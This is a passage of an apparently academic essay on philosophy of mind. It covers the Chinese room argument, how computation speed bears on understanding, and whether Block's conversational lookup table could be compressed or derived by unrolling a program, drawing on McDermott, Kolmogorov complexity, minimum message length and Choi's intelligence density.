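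Dennett also suspected that electronic computers might never be fast enough. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. A person doing one operation a second by hand would need 32 million years to match one second of the brain's work. If single neurons also used their molecules to compute, the brain would be faster still. Dennett said he would bet a considerable sum that anything with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, had an organic brain in control of it. By 2020, according to figures given by Šekrst and Skansi, the fastest supercomputer performed about 400 times as many operations a second as Sejnowski estimated for the brain. Language models on electronic chips now converse as fast as people read, so Dennett has lost the part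 of the bet that concerns conversation, though C-3PO could also walk and handle objects.

### Whether a slowed-down mind is still a mind

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees with Dennett. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1989 that extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would show nothing about whether we understand our own languages. People who correspond by sea mail, with months between letters, still understand each other's letters.

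Dennett's own example of patients with a form of Parkinson's disease also counts against him. He asks whether they are demented or have normal but terribly slow brains, and remarks that the condition is crippling either way. It does cripple their ability to cope, but if their brains are normal but slow, most of us would say that they still understand English and need more time. Similarly, it would be odd if the grasp of Chinese of the man in Searle's room depended on how patient his questioners were. So Dennett's argument works better for practical intelligence, which he was mainly discussing, than for understanding, which Searle denies to the room.

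Searle agrees with Maudlin on this point. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, report Searle's view that a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. His argument relies on this view, because if slowness alone could destroy understanding, the man's failure to understand Chinese would not show that a fast computer lacks understanding. But the view leaves him open to the reply that the slow room does understand and we fail to notice.

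### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland, philosophers with an interest in neuroscience, make the case with a parody. They imagine a critic of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone are not enough for luminance. To prove the last point, the critic has a man in a dark room wave a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

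The critic is wrong because the man waves the magnet too slowly to make visible light, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. At one wave a second, each wave would be 300,000 kilometres long, and human eyes respond only to waves shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre. Maxwell could have insisted that the room was full of light too feeble to see, but people in the 1860s would have laughed at him. The man in the Chinese room, at one step a second, is about 10¹⁴ times slower than the processor in the table above, a factor nearly as large.

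The psychologist Steven Pinker says Searle has slowed the computation down to a range where we no longer think of it as understanding, because understanding is normally much faster. Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that his room does not understand Chinese, since they think minds work like networks of neurons rather than by following rules about symbols. But they object more broadly that he assumes what he set out to prove, because he can't know just from imagining the room that rules about symbols could never produce meaning.

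In "Could a Machine Think?", Paul and Patricia Churchland use speed as evidence of how a system works. By the late 1970s, object-recognition programs took far longer than the eye and brain, although signals travel about a million times faster in a computer. The Churchlands took this as a sign that the programs had the wrong design. The brain processes millions of signals at once, and in a layered network each layer takes the same time whether it has four units or a hundred million, because its units work simultaneously. That advantage disappears in Searle's room, where one man has to do all the units' work in turn.

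Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, answers that the analogy with light fails because light has a physical explanation and symbols do not. Electromagnetic waves have effects of their own, which physicists could investigate. The 0s and 1s of a program have no physical properties to discover, and can only bring about the program's next step. If his critics mean the program as an abstract pattern, he argues, it has no physical powers, so nothing in it corresponds to the waves. If they mean the hardware, it does have such powers, but according to strong AI, the hardware is irrelevant.

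He adds that the same symbols could mean anything. Inside the room, he might decide to read them as chess moves, while somebody at the window takes them for predictions about the stock market. He asks which meaning the room would then give off. This example is less convincing than it looks, because although anyone can call a string of symbols a chess move, a reading that turned a long Chinese conversation into a legal game would need a complicated code, and that code would contain most of the chess.

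Searle's choice between pattern and hardware leaves out a third option, a running program. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this point with a parody in which a recipe is only marks on paper, marks are not enough for crumbliness, and so following a recipe could never produce a crumbly cake. Searle could reply that the crumbliness comes from the flour and butter, whereas according to strong AI any hardware that runs the program will do. This returns to the original disagreement over whether understanding depends on what a system is made of, as crumbliness does, or only on how its parts interact.

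The luminous room shows that seeing no understanding in a very slow system is poor evidence that there is none, but it gives no reason to think that the system does understand. Maxwell's theory predicted how fast electromagnetic waves would travel, and the prediction matched the measured speed of light. Nobody has a comparable theory that connects programs with understanding, and Churchland and Churchland themselves say that only further research can settle the question.

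### Whether the man could run any program at all

So far, both sides have assumed that the man could run the program if he had enough time. Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, denies that he could run every program. Searle relies on the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything that a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. He takes this to mean that the room can run any program, but Sprevak argues that it doesn't. Sprevak accepts that the room understands nothing, but concludes that understanding might still consist in running a program that the room can't run.

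The thesis concerns which answers a machine can reach, and two very different programs can reach the same answers. Levesque's Books A and B give the same sums, one by lookup and the other by addition. So the fact that the man can get the same results as some program doesn't show that he is running it. Searle does not address this in his answer to Churchland and Churchland. He says that a machine working one step at a time can compute any function that a parallel machine can, and infers that if a man doesn't understand by computing a function, a parallel machine wouldn't either.

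Searle's second answer for networks is the Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English and who work in parallel, each doing the job of one unit. Churchland and Churchland reply that a reasonably accurate copy of a brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If that many people were assembled, the result might be a large, slow, oddly made brain, and the Churchlands would expect it to think.

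In *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis*, Petters and Jung (2018) find a different gap. The Church-Turing thesis covers programs that receive all their input at the start and stop with an answer. Many modern programs take new input while they run, consult a clock, or accept changes to their own instructions, and some, such as operating systems, are meant to run indefinitely. Petters and Jung conclude that what holds for Searle's room may not hold for such programs, and that each kind would have to be checked separately.

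Speed matters more for a robot than for a typed conversation. In a conversation, the man can treat each message, together with his notes on the earlier ones, as a new input and work out the reply, however long that takes. To run a program that catches a ball, he would have to finish each calculation before the ball went past. He could work from a recording of the ball's flight, but then he would be repeating the calculation without catching anything.

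Filipović (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, argues that Sprevak's objection cannot stand alone, and that to keep his conclusion Sprevak must either give up part of the objection or borrow one of the usual replies to Searle. The man in the room can do every multiplication and addition that a computer does when it runs the language model, and write down every intermediate result. Anyone who says he is still not running the same program has to name something his version lacks, and the obvious candidates are the computer's speed and its ability to do many steps at once. Both are facts about the hardware, which strong AI, as Searle defined it, treats as irrelevant. Anyone who appeals to them has moved to a view like Dennett's, on which the right program needs the right kind of machine.

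## What compressing the lookup table would produce

Searle's man could at least store a compact program, but nobody could store a table of replies for an hour's conversation. *Lossless compression* shortens data so that we can restore the original exactly. It might make the table small enough to store, but only by turning it into a program that works out the replies.

### Savings that still leave a table

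Compressing the text of the replies would barely shrink the table. Shieber's rate of 16.7 bits a second gives about 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ typical conversations for an hour of speech, and it already assumes that English is compressed to one bit per character. Shrinking every 1,300-bit reply to a single bit would lower the exponent of 18,000 by only about three, because the table's size comes mainly from its number of rows. To compress it usefully, we would have to find a rule that relates conversations to replies, then leave out the rows that the rule can supply.

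To illustrate the possible savings, suppose the judge may type only "yes" or "no", and the machine always replies with the number of times the judge has typed "yes" so far. The table for ten turns has 2,046 rows.

The table can be made smaller by dropping the machine's own lines from the keys, the strings that the machine matches against the conversation. Block's first machine chooses at random among all the stored conversations that fit so far, so it needs both sides of each one. If the team keeps only one reply for each situation, the judge's lines determine the machine's. McDermott can then look up "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" under "It's so sunny today" and "Yes, I lied", without the machine's remark about the forecast that came between them. Keeping one reply instead of ten at each of fifty turns makes the list 10⁵⁰ times shorter.

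Another way to compress the table is to store shared beginnings only once, as Block's tree does. In the toy example, the 1,024 complete conversations contain 10,240 replies, and the tree stores 2,046. With fifty turns and an enormous choice of messages, the list stores fifty replies for each complete conversation and the tree stores just over one. The tree is therefore about fifty times smaller, a reduction of less than two powers of ten.

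Block also suggested holding the test in Basic English, which has 850 words. McDermott's tree, with the arithmetic corrected, has about 10¹⁸³⁷⁶ nodes. It would have about 10¹³⁸⁰⁰ if his judge chose from 850 common words instead of 10,000, with the same allowance for invented names and punctuation. This is the largest reduction so far, but it comes from forbidding most conversations and requires the judge to cooperate.

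We can also merge the branches of two conversations if the machine would treat them alike from then on. In the toy example, "yes, no" and "no, yes" both leave the count at 1, so they can share one continuation. After ten turns there are only eleven possible counts, and the whole table shrinks from 2,046 rows to 65. Aunt Bertha might likewise give the same reply to "Looks like rain" and "It looks like rain". Block proposed letting her get confused, or ramble on regardless of what the judge says. McDermott points out that these tricks save space by merging branches, so that the machine keeps no record of how the conversations differed.

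A judge can ask about earlier remarks, so the machine must remember some of the conversation. Suppose we could store 10²⁰ entries, which is about as many as Levesque thought possible in 2009. A merged table for fifty turns could then distinguish a billion kinds of message and two billion situations at each turn. With two billion situations, the machine can remember 31 bits about the conversation so far. That is enough for two names from a list of 10,000, which take 27 bits, and little else. Each further bit the machine must remember doubles the number of situations.

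### Registers and the start of computation

A *register* is a storage location that holds information from the conversation. In McDermott's example, the judge gives the name Pradeep and warns that there will be a question about it later. Without a register, the tree would need a separate branch for each name the judge could have given, such as Fred or Michio, even though the branches would differ only in the name. With a register, one branch is enough, because the machine can match the message against a pattern with a gap in it, copy whatever fills the gap into the register, and later print "I haven't forgotten: It's" followed by the contents.

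Storing one name from a list of 10,000 takes 14 bits in a register, whereas copying a branch for each name takes 10,000 times the space of one branch. In the toy example, a register that holds the count replaces the whole table. The machine adds one when the judge says "yes" and prints the count, and it can do this for any number of turns.

The table below compares these savings with the 18,376 powers of ten in McDermott's tree. The last two rows use generous assumptions, because a register for the judge's name helps only in conversations where the judge gives a name.

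| Change | Powers of ten saved |
|---|---|
| Replies of one bit instead of 1,300 | 3 |
| One stored reply for each situation instead of ten | 50 |
| Shared beginnings | 1.7 |
| Basic English | about 4,550 |
| A thousand interchangeable wordings for every message | 150 |
| Ten registers for names, useful in every conversation | 40 |

McDermott's tree already includes the second and third savings. All the others together would still leave more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ rows.

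Retrieval turns into computation gradually. The tree only follows a path to a stored reply, and so does the merged table, although whoever merged it had to work out which differences mattered. The machine with a register prints sentences that nobody stored, and its later replies depend on what it did with an earlier message. Choi describes the difference in terms of reuse. A table needs separate storage for each output, while an algorithm stores a rule once and applies it to every input. On this view, the toy table begins to compute a little when its branches merge, and computes fully when a single instruction to add one serves for every turn. Levesque's Books A and B differ in the same way, since Book B is what Book A compresses to once somebody has found the rule for sums.

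### Whether saving memory adds intelligence

Block thought that programmers might find many tricks "to reduce the memory load without making the machine any smarter". He also noted that a machine doesn't have to do better than most people. People misread sentences, get bored, follow their own associations, or spend the test complaining about how long it is. A machine that imitated such a person might need only a few trees and some tricks like ELIZA's.

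ELIZA supports Block's view of registers. If someone typed "My boyfriend made me come here", the program stored the sentence. When it later found no keyword, it could ask whether the current remark had anything to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here". ELIZA was using a register, but Block regarded it as totally without intelligence. Nobody would call the machine that types every message backwards clever either, although its one-line rule replaces an enormous table.

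McDermott objects that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". If every programming technique counts as a trick, then any program that talks like an ordinary person is a table plus tricks, and describing it that way no longer shows that it is stupid. His first ground rule is therefore that the table must be exhaustive, with a stored reply for every possible conversation. In his view, anyone who takes shortcuts is doing AI research, probably badly. He puts the burden of proof on those who believe an "almost exhaustive" program could pass the test while avoiding the hard problems of representing knowledge and following a conversation.

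McDermott's evidence is the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test. The interviews usually lasted five minutes, and the organisers asked the judges not to probe too sharply. Some contestants recommended inventing zany characters, getting the judges to talk about themselves, or printing long prepared speeches to use up the time. Their programs had scripts and registers, much as Block imagined, and McDermott found them very easy to expose. He thinks people see such a program, suppose that one ten times as long would get through an interview ten times as long, and conclude that a trivial program could pass the test.

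The size of the tree also supports McDermott's argument. To get from 10¹⁸³⁷⁶ nodes down to 10²⁰, the tricks would have to cut the exponent by 99.9%. Almost none of the compressed machine's conversational ability would come from its remaining stored replies. Whether it was intelligent would depend on the tricks, so Block could no longer rely on everyone's agreement that looking things up is stupid. But a large saving doesn't always indicate intelligence, as the backwards typist shows. Whether it does depends on what the rule has to do, and nobody has found a rule for open-ended conversation as simple as typing backwards or counting the word "yes".

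### Why almost no table can be compressed

Most possible lookup tables, like most strings of coin tosses, cannot be generated by a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ tables of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁺¹ programs of at most *n* − *c* bits, so the fraction of tables that can be shortened by *c* or more bits is less than 2¹⁻ᶜ.

Suppose the machine in the toy test may also say only "yes" or "no". A table for ten turns is then a string of 2,046 bits, and there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ different tables, one for each way of answering. Fewer than one in 10³⁰⁷ of them can be compressed to half its length.

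McDermott meets the same obstacle when he pictures the tree as an electronic circuit. Recording the machine's place in the tree takes only about 50,000 bits by his estimate, though his figure of 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes implies 58,000, or about seven kilobytes. But the circuitry that takes the machine from one place to the next grows exponentially with *n* for a randomly chosen function of *n* bits. Choi cites Claude Shannon's original 1949 result that almost all functions with *n* yes-or-no inputs need circuits of about 2ⁿ/*n* components.

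A typical table the size of Aunt Bertha's could not be compressed much. Its replies have nothing to do with the messages, and nearly all of them are gibberish. But a table that passes the Turing test is very unusual and could have a short description.

### How short the description could be

Suppose a program *p* can hold Aunt Bertha's side of a conversation. We can then describe the whole table without listing it, by saying "for every series of messages that a judge could type within the time limit, run *p* and write down its reply". If |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits, *T* is the time limit, and *K* is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the table, then

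*K*(table) ≤ |*p*| + (bits needed to state *T*) + (a constant)

The constant covers the fixed instructions for going through the messages. The time limit is written in seconds, so one hour (3,600) takes 12 bits and ten hours (36,000) takes 16. Even with a few more bits to mark where the number ends, extending the test from one hour to ten barely lengthens the description, while the number of rows grows from about 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ to 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰.

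The table can't have a description much shorter than the shortest program that gives the same replies. Given any short description *d* of the table, we could write a program that rebuilds the table from *d* and looks up the right row. That program would give the same replies as *p* and be only a fixed number of bits longer than *d*. So for a given time limit, the most compressed form of the table and the shortest such program have nearly the same length.

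The length of the compressed table depends on how much information it takes to specify Aunt Bertha. Choi estimates that a brain's synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, hold about 10¹⁴ bits. If a program of that size could give her replies, it would be a compressed version of the table, and at 12.5 terabytes it would fit on a single large hard disk. If producing her replies required simulating every atom in her body, the description might take about 10³¹ bits. Both figures are tiny compared with the size of the full table.

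The bound requires *p* to give the same reply whenever it receives the same messages. If the program tossed a fresh coin for each reply, and we recorded every result in its own row, the table would contain about as many random bits as it has rows and would hardly compress. McDermott avoids this by modelling the machine as a Turing machine that reads its random numbers from the same fixed tape in every interview. No judge could tell the difference, because each judge talks to the machine only once. The description then has to include the random bits on that tape.

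No general method can find the shortest description. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) note that we can keep making a file smaller by pulling out patterns but can never declare the process finished. A table made by a short program can look like noise until someone discovers the program. The equation above therefore gives the smallest size the table could reach, but not a way to shrink it.

### Time against storage

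A computer normally restores all of a compressed file when opening it. Doing this with Aunt Bertha's table would bring back the original problem, because the full table would not fit in the universe. But the machine needs only one row at each turn, and decompressing that row by itself is the same as running *p* on the judge's messages so far to get a reply.

Gauvrit and colleagues describe a trade-off between storage and time. If we ignore how long signals take to cross the table, a lookup takes the same time whatever the table's size, but the whole table has to be stored. Compression reduces the storage needed, but the machine then needs time to work out each reply. Like the physicist Charles Bennett, they hold that the calculation needed to recover the data matters as much as the compression.

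Many methods lie between a full table and a program that stores no answers. Choi compares ways of multiplying. A table of all products of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries and gives 34 × 27 in one lookup. Choi puts its size at 70,000 bits, at 7 bits an entry, but 99 × 99 is 9,801, which takes 14 bits, so 140,000 would be closer. The school method needs a ten-by-ten table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits. It takes four lookups and some additions to find 34 × 27, and works for numbers of any length.

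Choi also imagines a man with a scratchpad who can only add single digits. He finds 3 × 4 by adding 3 four times. For 34 × 27, he needs 18 such additions just to get the four partial products. He stores the least of all and does the most calculation. Choi regards the multiplication table that schoolchildren memorise as a store of results they would otherwise have to work out each time. A person who knows the table is still multiplying, and most practical programs likewise store some results and calculate the rest.

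A short description of a table is no use if it takes too long to run. One table that McDermott imagines answers any mathematical conjecture with a proof or a counterexample. If the answer takes more than an hour to print, the judge types the conjecture again with "Hour 2" after it. A short program can fill in this table, at least for answers that fit, by trying every possible text in order and checking whether it settles the conjecture. The table therefore compresses extremely well, but the full version would be too large to store, and the program would take exponentially long to produce an answer of any interesting length.

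To make conversation practical, the compressed table has to be both short and fast to run. Aaronson's speculation that every program able to pass the Turing test is exponentially inefficient would mean that Aunt Bertha's table has no such compression. Today's language models make that hard to believe.

### Unrolling a program into a table

McDermott's main argument, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2014, goes in the opposite direction. He turns a program that converses intelligently into a table through a series of changes that never affect its replies.

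He first asks us, as another ground rule, to leave open the possibility of a computer model of Aunt Bertha with all her beliefs and other mental states, except perhaps conscious experience. Someone who rejects this rule thinks no program could have a mind, and in that case the lookup table adds nothing to the argument. Block can't object to the rule, since he believes some machines that manipulate symbols could be intelligent.

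The model runs in a loop. It reads a message, reacts to it in the light of what it knows, updates its knowledge, and reads the next message. An alarm stops it after an hour. Compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a computer, often "unroll" short loops to save time. For example, they may write out three rounds in a row so that the computer doesn't have to check after each one whether to go on. McDermott unrolls Aunt Bertha's loop completely:

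1. He adds a limit on the time remaining. After each exchange, the program subtracts the shortest time in which the judge could have typed the message, along with the time the reply took. The loop must then end after a finite number of rounds.
2. He replaces the instruction to read a message and react to it with a separate branch for every message the judge could type, which makes about 10³⁶⁷ branches.
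3. Within a branch, the message and the program's knowledge are both fixed, so he carries out the reaction in advance. All that remains is an instruction to print a certain reply with certain timings.
4. Each branch leads to another round of the loop, with its own updated knowledge. He treats that round in the same way, and continues until the time has run out everywhere.
5. He rearranges the nested tests into a single list. Each item then has the form "if the first message was this and the second was that, print the following".

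That list is the lookup table. Two rounds of unrolling turn the program that counts how often the judge says "yes" into a table with six rows.

| Judge's messages | Reply |
|---|---|
| yes | 1 |
| no | 0 |
| yes, yes | 2 |
| yes, no | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 |
| no, no | 0 |

The counter disappears because the unrolling has already done all the counting. Aunt Bertha's knowledge disappears too. The model might have contained a record that her husband's name is Herb, but the finished table has only a vast number of rows in which a question about her husband gets the reply "Herb".

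### Where the intelligence would go

McDermott finds no plausible point in this process at which the model would lose its mental states, since every step is of a kind that compilers perform without changing what a program does. He concludes that Block's machine could be an intelligent program in an odd form, with a lifespan of one hour. He claims only that Block can't rule this out, not that every table that passes the test is intelligent.

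Block had already written that his point would stand if the programmers worked out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological or physiological theory. He also said that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, because it would still process information in the most elementary way. He would presumably say that the program loses its intelligence as unrolling replaces its reasoning with stored results.

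McDermott is right that we can't point to a single step at which this happens, but that doesn't show that nothing is lost. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Someone who is sure that the table is unintelligent could also use the argument in reverse, concluding that the original model never had any intelligence because no step takes it away.

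A half-unrolled program suggests how the loss could be gradual. It would answer the judge's first 25 messages from stored rows, then start the model with the knowledge it would have had by that stage and run it live for the rest of the test. We could say that the program retrieves replies in the first half of the conversation and thinks in the second. Each further round of unrolling makes the thinking start later. On this account, thinking starts at a definite moment in a partly unrolled program and never starts in the full table.

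McDermott's remaining ground rule, which excludes any table that people wrote by acting out the conversations, also raises a difficulty for him. His argument for it starts with one actor who secretly takes the test in place of a machine, which is plainly cheating. He then imagines 10³⁶⁷ actors, each of whom records a reply to one possible next message before the judge has typed anything. The machine plays back the one recording that fits. Next he has the actors work two messages ahead, then three, until they have recorded the entire table in advance. He sees no credible point at which the delay becomes so long that the judge is no longer talking to the actors, so he concludes that the table only passes on their thoughts.

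Block compares his own machine with a two-way radio, which also passes on someone else's intelligence. He sees a difference, since the person at the other end of a radio hears the questions, whereas the people who wrote the table never do. McDermott doesn't think this matters, because if a live actor's replies don't count as the machine's, neither do replies recorded beforehand.

The same reasoning seems to apply to the unrolled model. Step 3 carries out the model's reaction to a known message with known knowledge, just as the model does when it talks to a judge. If the model has mental states while it runs, it presumably has them during the unrolling too, across many conversations. McDermott says that the transformations themselves have no mental states, but they include running the model. The finished table then looks like a recording of the model's thoughts, as the other table was a recording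 of the actors'. He could answer that the actors are outsiders, while the model is the program he transformed, but this assumes that the table is still the same program, which is the point in dispute.

People had compared the table to a recording long before McDermott's paper. In a mailing-list message, *Re: PHIL/AI: Humongous Lookup Table*, More (1997) quotes with approval a contributor, Hal, who said that the table is a conduit to the person or program that created it, and that the mind is in that creator. On this view, the table is no objection to the Turing test, because the judge is really talking to whatever wrote the replies. In another mailing-list post, *Re: Implementation*, hal (1999) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec thought the table no less conscious than an ordinary program that passes the test.

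The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, whom McDermott quotes, compare the table to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up and doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott calls this misplaced anthropomorphism, because it imagines a person doing the job of one part of the computer and then attributes that person's ignorance to the whole computer. He thinks Searle makes the same mistake with the man in the room. Computers also work in layers. A program written in Java runs on a simulated machine that looks up its instructions in a table, and underneath it another machine does the same, so it isn't clear which part we should compare to a person.

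Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson raise a better objection, that the table's earlier states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones. In the toy example, suppose we change the row for "yes" so that the machine replies 7. The rows for two messages stay the same, because each row is independent of the others, so the machine may say 7 and then 2. If we instead start the original program's counter at 6, every later reply changes too, because the replies all depend on a shared record of the conversation.

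McDermott replies that this role differs only in detail from the one that states play in a longer-lived program. He points out that almost all complex computations, like the table, never return to an earlier state. He also dismisses the complaint that the table would repeat itself if a judge said the same things again, because anything we could reset to its starting state would do so. These answers address the complaints about repetition but not the missing record. The unrolling preserves every reply the program would give, and so everything a judge could test, but it loses the way one part of the program's activity depends on another, which is where Block thinks intelligence lies.

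## Program size as part of the test for understanding

A judge will get the same replies at the same speed from McDermott's original model of Aunt Bertha and from the table he makes from it, so anyone who thinks that only the model is intelligent needs a reason from outside the conversation. The obvious difference is size, since the model might fit on a disk and the table would not fit in the universe.

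### A Turing test that also requires compression

Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, answer Searle by requiring a machine to pass the Turing test with a compressed representation of the subjects it talks about. The title of their 1998 version includes the word "non-behavioural", so they openly judge more than the replies. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, describes the compression requirement as a way to test inductive learning, the ability to get from examples to a general rule. If two programs do equally well in conversation, the more compressed one is the more intelligent.

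The link between compression and learning comes from the statistical theory of minimum message length, which Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced in 1968. *How to do Inductive Inference using Information Theory* (Wallace, 1993) is about reasoning from particular observations to general propositions, such as "all cats have claws". The method represents a set of data as a message in two parts. The first part states a theory, and the second gives the data in the shortened form that theory allows. The best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

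Suppose the data are the past tenses of 5,000 English verbs, and the receiver already has a list of the verbs. Spelling out every past tense takes 200,000 bits, at eight letters a word and five bits a letter. The theory "add -ed", with the usual spelling adjustments, might take 500 bits, and the second part of the message lists only the exceptions. If there are 200 exceptions, and each needs 13 bits to identify the verb and 40 to spell its past tense, they take 10,600 bits. The whole message is then 11,100 bits.

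A more elaborate theory is justified only if it shortens the rest of the message by more bits than it adds. A 200-bit rule that turns "sing" into "sang" and "drink" into "drank" might save 40 bits per verb, after counting the bits needed to say which verbs follow it. The rule then shortens the whole message if it covers ten verbs but not if it covers two. If the theory's length didn't count, one could make the second part of the message as short as one liked by putting every exception into the theory.

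Someone who has the rule can also give the past tense of a verb invented yesterday, which the full list doesn't include. A short message is evidence of a pattern, because a random string can hardly ever be shortened by as much as 189,000 bits.

Some compression methods predict each item by averaging over all the available theories, with more weight on those that have done well so far, instead of stating one theory. Dowe, Hernández Orallo and Das (2011), in *Compression and intelligence*, argue that two-part messages, which do state a theory, are better suited to agents that have limited resources or have to cooperate. One person can tell another to add "-ed" but couldn't pass on an average over millions of rules. Dowe and colleagues warn against a naive view of intelligence as compression that ignores such differences.

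The proposal requires a program to hold a conversation as well as to be compressed. ELIZA was tiny, but it fails because it cannot keep up a conversation. The range of the conversation matters too. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) describe a program that regularly scores close to 100, the supposed human average, on IQ tests. One conclusion they consider is that such tests are easy to automate because giving them takes little intelligence. The examiner only needs a list of questions with known answers, whereas the judge in a Turing test can react to what the machine has just said.

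Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), say that Dowe's requirement rules out objections based on lookup tables. That answers Block, but Searle never relied on a table. The computer scientist Judea Pearl overlooks this when he proposes a "mini" Turing test restricted to questions about cause and effect. He dismisses the lookup table because it would need more entries than atoms in the universe, and concludes that a machine could pass only with an efficient representation, such as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a method for getting answers out of it. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) objects that Pearl misrepresents Searle, who did not introduce the table and meant his argument to apply to any program. To answer Searle, one would need a reason to think that compression is part of what understanding is.

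### Understanding as compression

Philosophers of science have offered a reason to consider size when judging how well people understand something. According to Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019), one person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter representation.

Wilkenfeld's example is a logic class just before an exam. The students may be able to recite a proof of twenty or thirty steps that their teacher couldn't. The teacher doesn't need to memorise it, because he can rebuild it from some basic facts and rules he remembers. Wilkenfeld also recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire proof that a certain logical system is sound, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. The student would have been lost if he had forgotten even one trivial step. Wilkenfeld compares him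 to a logician in Searle's Chinese room.

Wilkenfeld argues that this account is not unfair to people with good memories, who have no need to compress anything, because a person can have both the memorized and the compressed form at once. He knows the multiplication table up to twelve by heart and can also rebuild it by repeated addition. Someone who only knows which button to press on a calculator doesn't understand much, because the method that produces the answers is not in their head.

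Not every saving in length improves understanding. Logicians can replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". This system has fewer basic parts, but most people find it much harder to follow. Wilkenfeld says that for most of us it is a matter of brute memorisation, not compression. He counts only the kinds of compression that people can use. A computer might store a proof efficiently by exploiting the repetition of certain strings of symbols, but a person who did this would not understand the proof any better. *Compressing Graphs*, a later paper in the same tradition, suggests that what we grasp when we understand something has the form of a compressible network of connected points.

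Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a state of persons and sets languages aside as a possible special case, so we can't directly infer from his thesis whether the room understands Chinese. Searle could even accept the thesis, because the man who has memorised a compact rulebook can generate Chinese sentences but can't use the rulebook to work out whether the customer ate the hamburger. By Wilkenfeld's standard, he doesn't understand the story. Defenders of the systems reply would say that the whole system can generate that information, since it gives the right answer when someone asks.

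### Choi's measure of intelligence density

Choi applies a similar idea to any physical system, whether or not it is a person. He defines the *intelligence density* of a system as

log₂ *N* / *C*

where *C* is the system's description length in bits and *N* is the number of independent outputs it can give in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if having one of them doesn't help us to describe the other more briefly. This condition excludes a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces random-looking numbers by a fixed rule, because each number determines the next.

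A system *memorises* if its description has to grow with the number of its outputs, and *knows* a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without limit. Choi stresses that the test is how the density changes as the subject gets larger, not its value at any one size.

His example of memorising is a multiplication table. The ten-by-ten table has 100 entries of about 7 bits, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.009. He gives a density of 0.00005 for a hundred-by-hundred table, but it should be 0.0002 using his own figure of 70,000 bits, or 0.0001 using the corrected size of 140,000 bits. Block's table for 100-word conversations has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

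An adder is a circuit that adds two binary numbers of a fixed width. Each position needs about five logic gates, components that combine two bits into one. Choi estimates that describing a gate takes about 4 bits, so each position takes about 20 bits, ignoring the wiring. There are 2²ⁿ possible pairs of *n*-bit numbers, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 2*n*. Dividing this by the circuit's size of 20*n* bits gives a density of 0.1 at every width. Choi concludes that adders compute sums but don't know addition, because handling longer numbers takes more hardware.

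The school method of multiplication has a fixed description of about 800 bits. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so the density is about 6.6*n* / 800, which grows without limit as *n* increases.

| System | Description in bits | log₂ *N* | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-by-ten multiplication table | 700 | 6.6 | 0.009 |
| Hundred-by-hundred table | 140,000 | 13.3 | 0.0001 |
| Block's table, 100-word conversations | 10⁴⁰³ | 1,330 | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |
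| Adder for 8-bit numbers | 160 | 16 | 0.1 |
| Adder for 64-bit numbers | 1,280 | 128 | 0.1 |
| School multiplication, 2 digits | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| School multiplication, 1,000 digits | 800 | 6,640 | 8.3 |

In these calculations Choi counts pairs of inputs, although his definition refers to outputs. The 100 products in the small table have only 37 different values, and the 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers have 511 different sums. Correcting this would roughly halve the adder's density, but the density would still be the same at every width, so his classification wouldn't change.

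A more serious problem is that the variety of a system's outputs may come entirely from its inputs. The machine that types every message backwards is an example. If its rule takes 200 bits, its density for messages of 1,000 letters is 4,700 / 200, or 23.5, nearly three times that of school multiplication with 1,000 digits. Its outputs are independent only because the messages are. Choi could reply that the machine does know how to reverse messages, and that densities for different subjects are not comparable. But then a high density shows only that a system has a general method, not that the method takes any intelligence.

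The density also does not depend on whether the answers are right. Choi describes a system that generalises but gives wrong answers as powerful but poorly calibrated.

### Whether arithmetic proves that the rulebook must contain algorithms

Choi also has an argument about Searle's room that doesn't use the density. A Chinese speaker can answer questions about arithmetic, so a room that passes the Turing test must be able to answer them too. There are infinitely many such questions, so a table of the answers would be infinitely long, but a rulebook has a finite number of pages. Choi concludes (Proposition 1) that the arithmetic part of any finite rulebook that passes must be an algorithm. He extends the reasoning to geography, history and everything else people might talk about.

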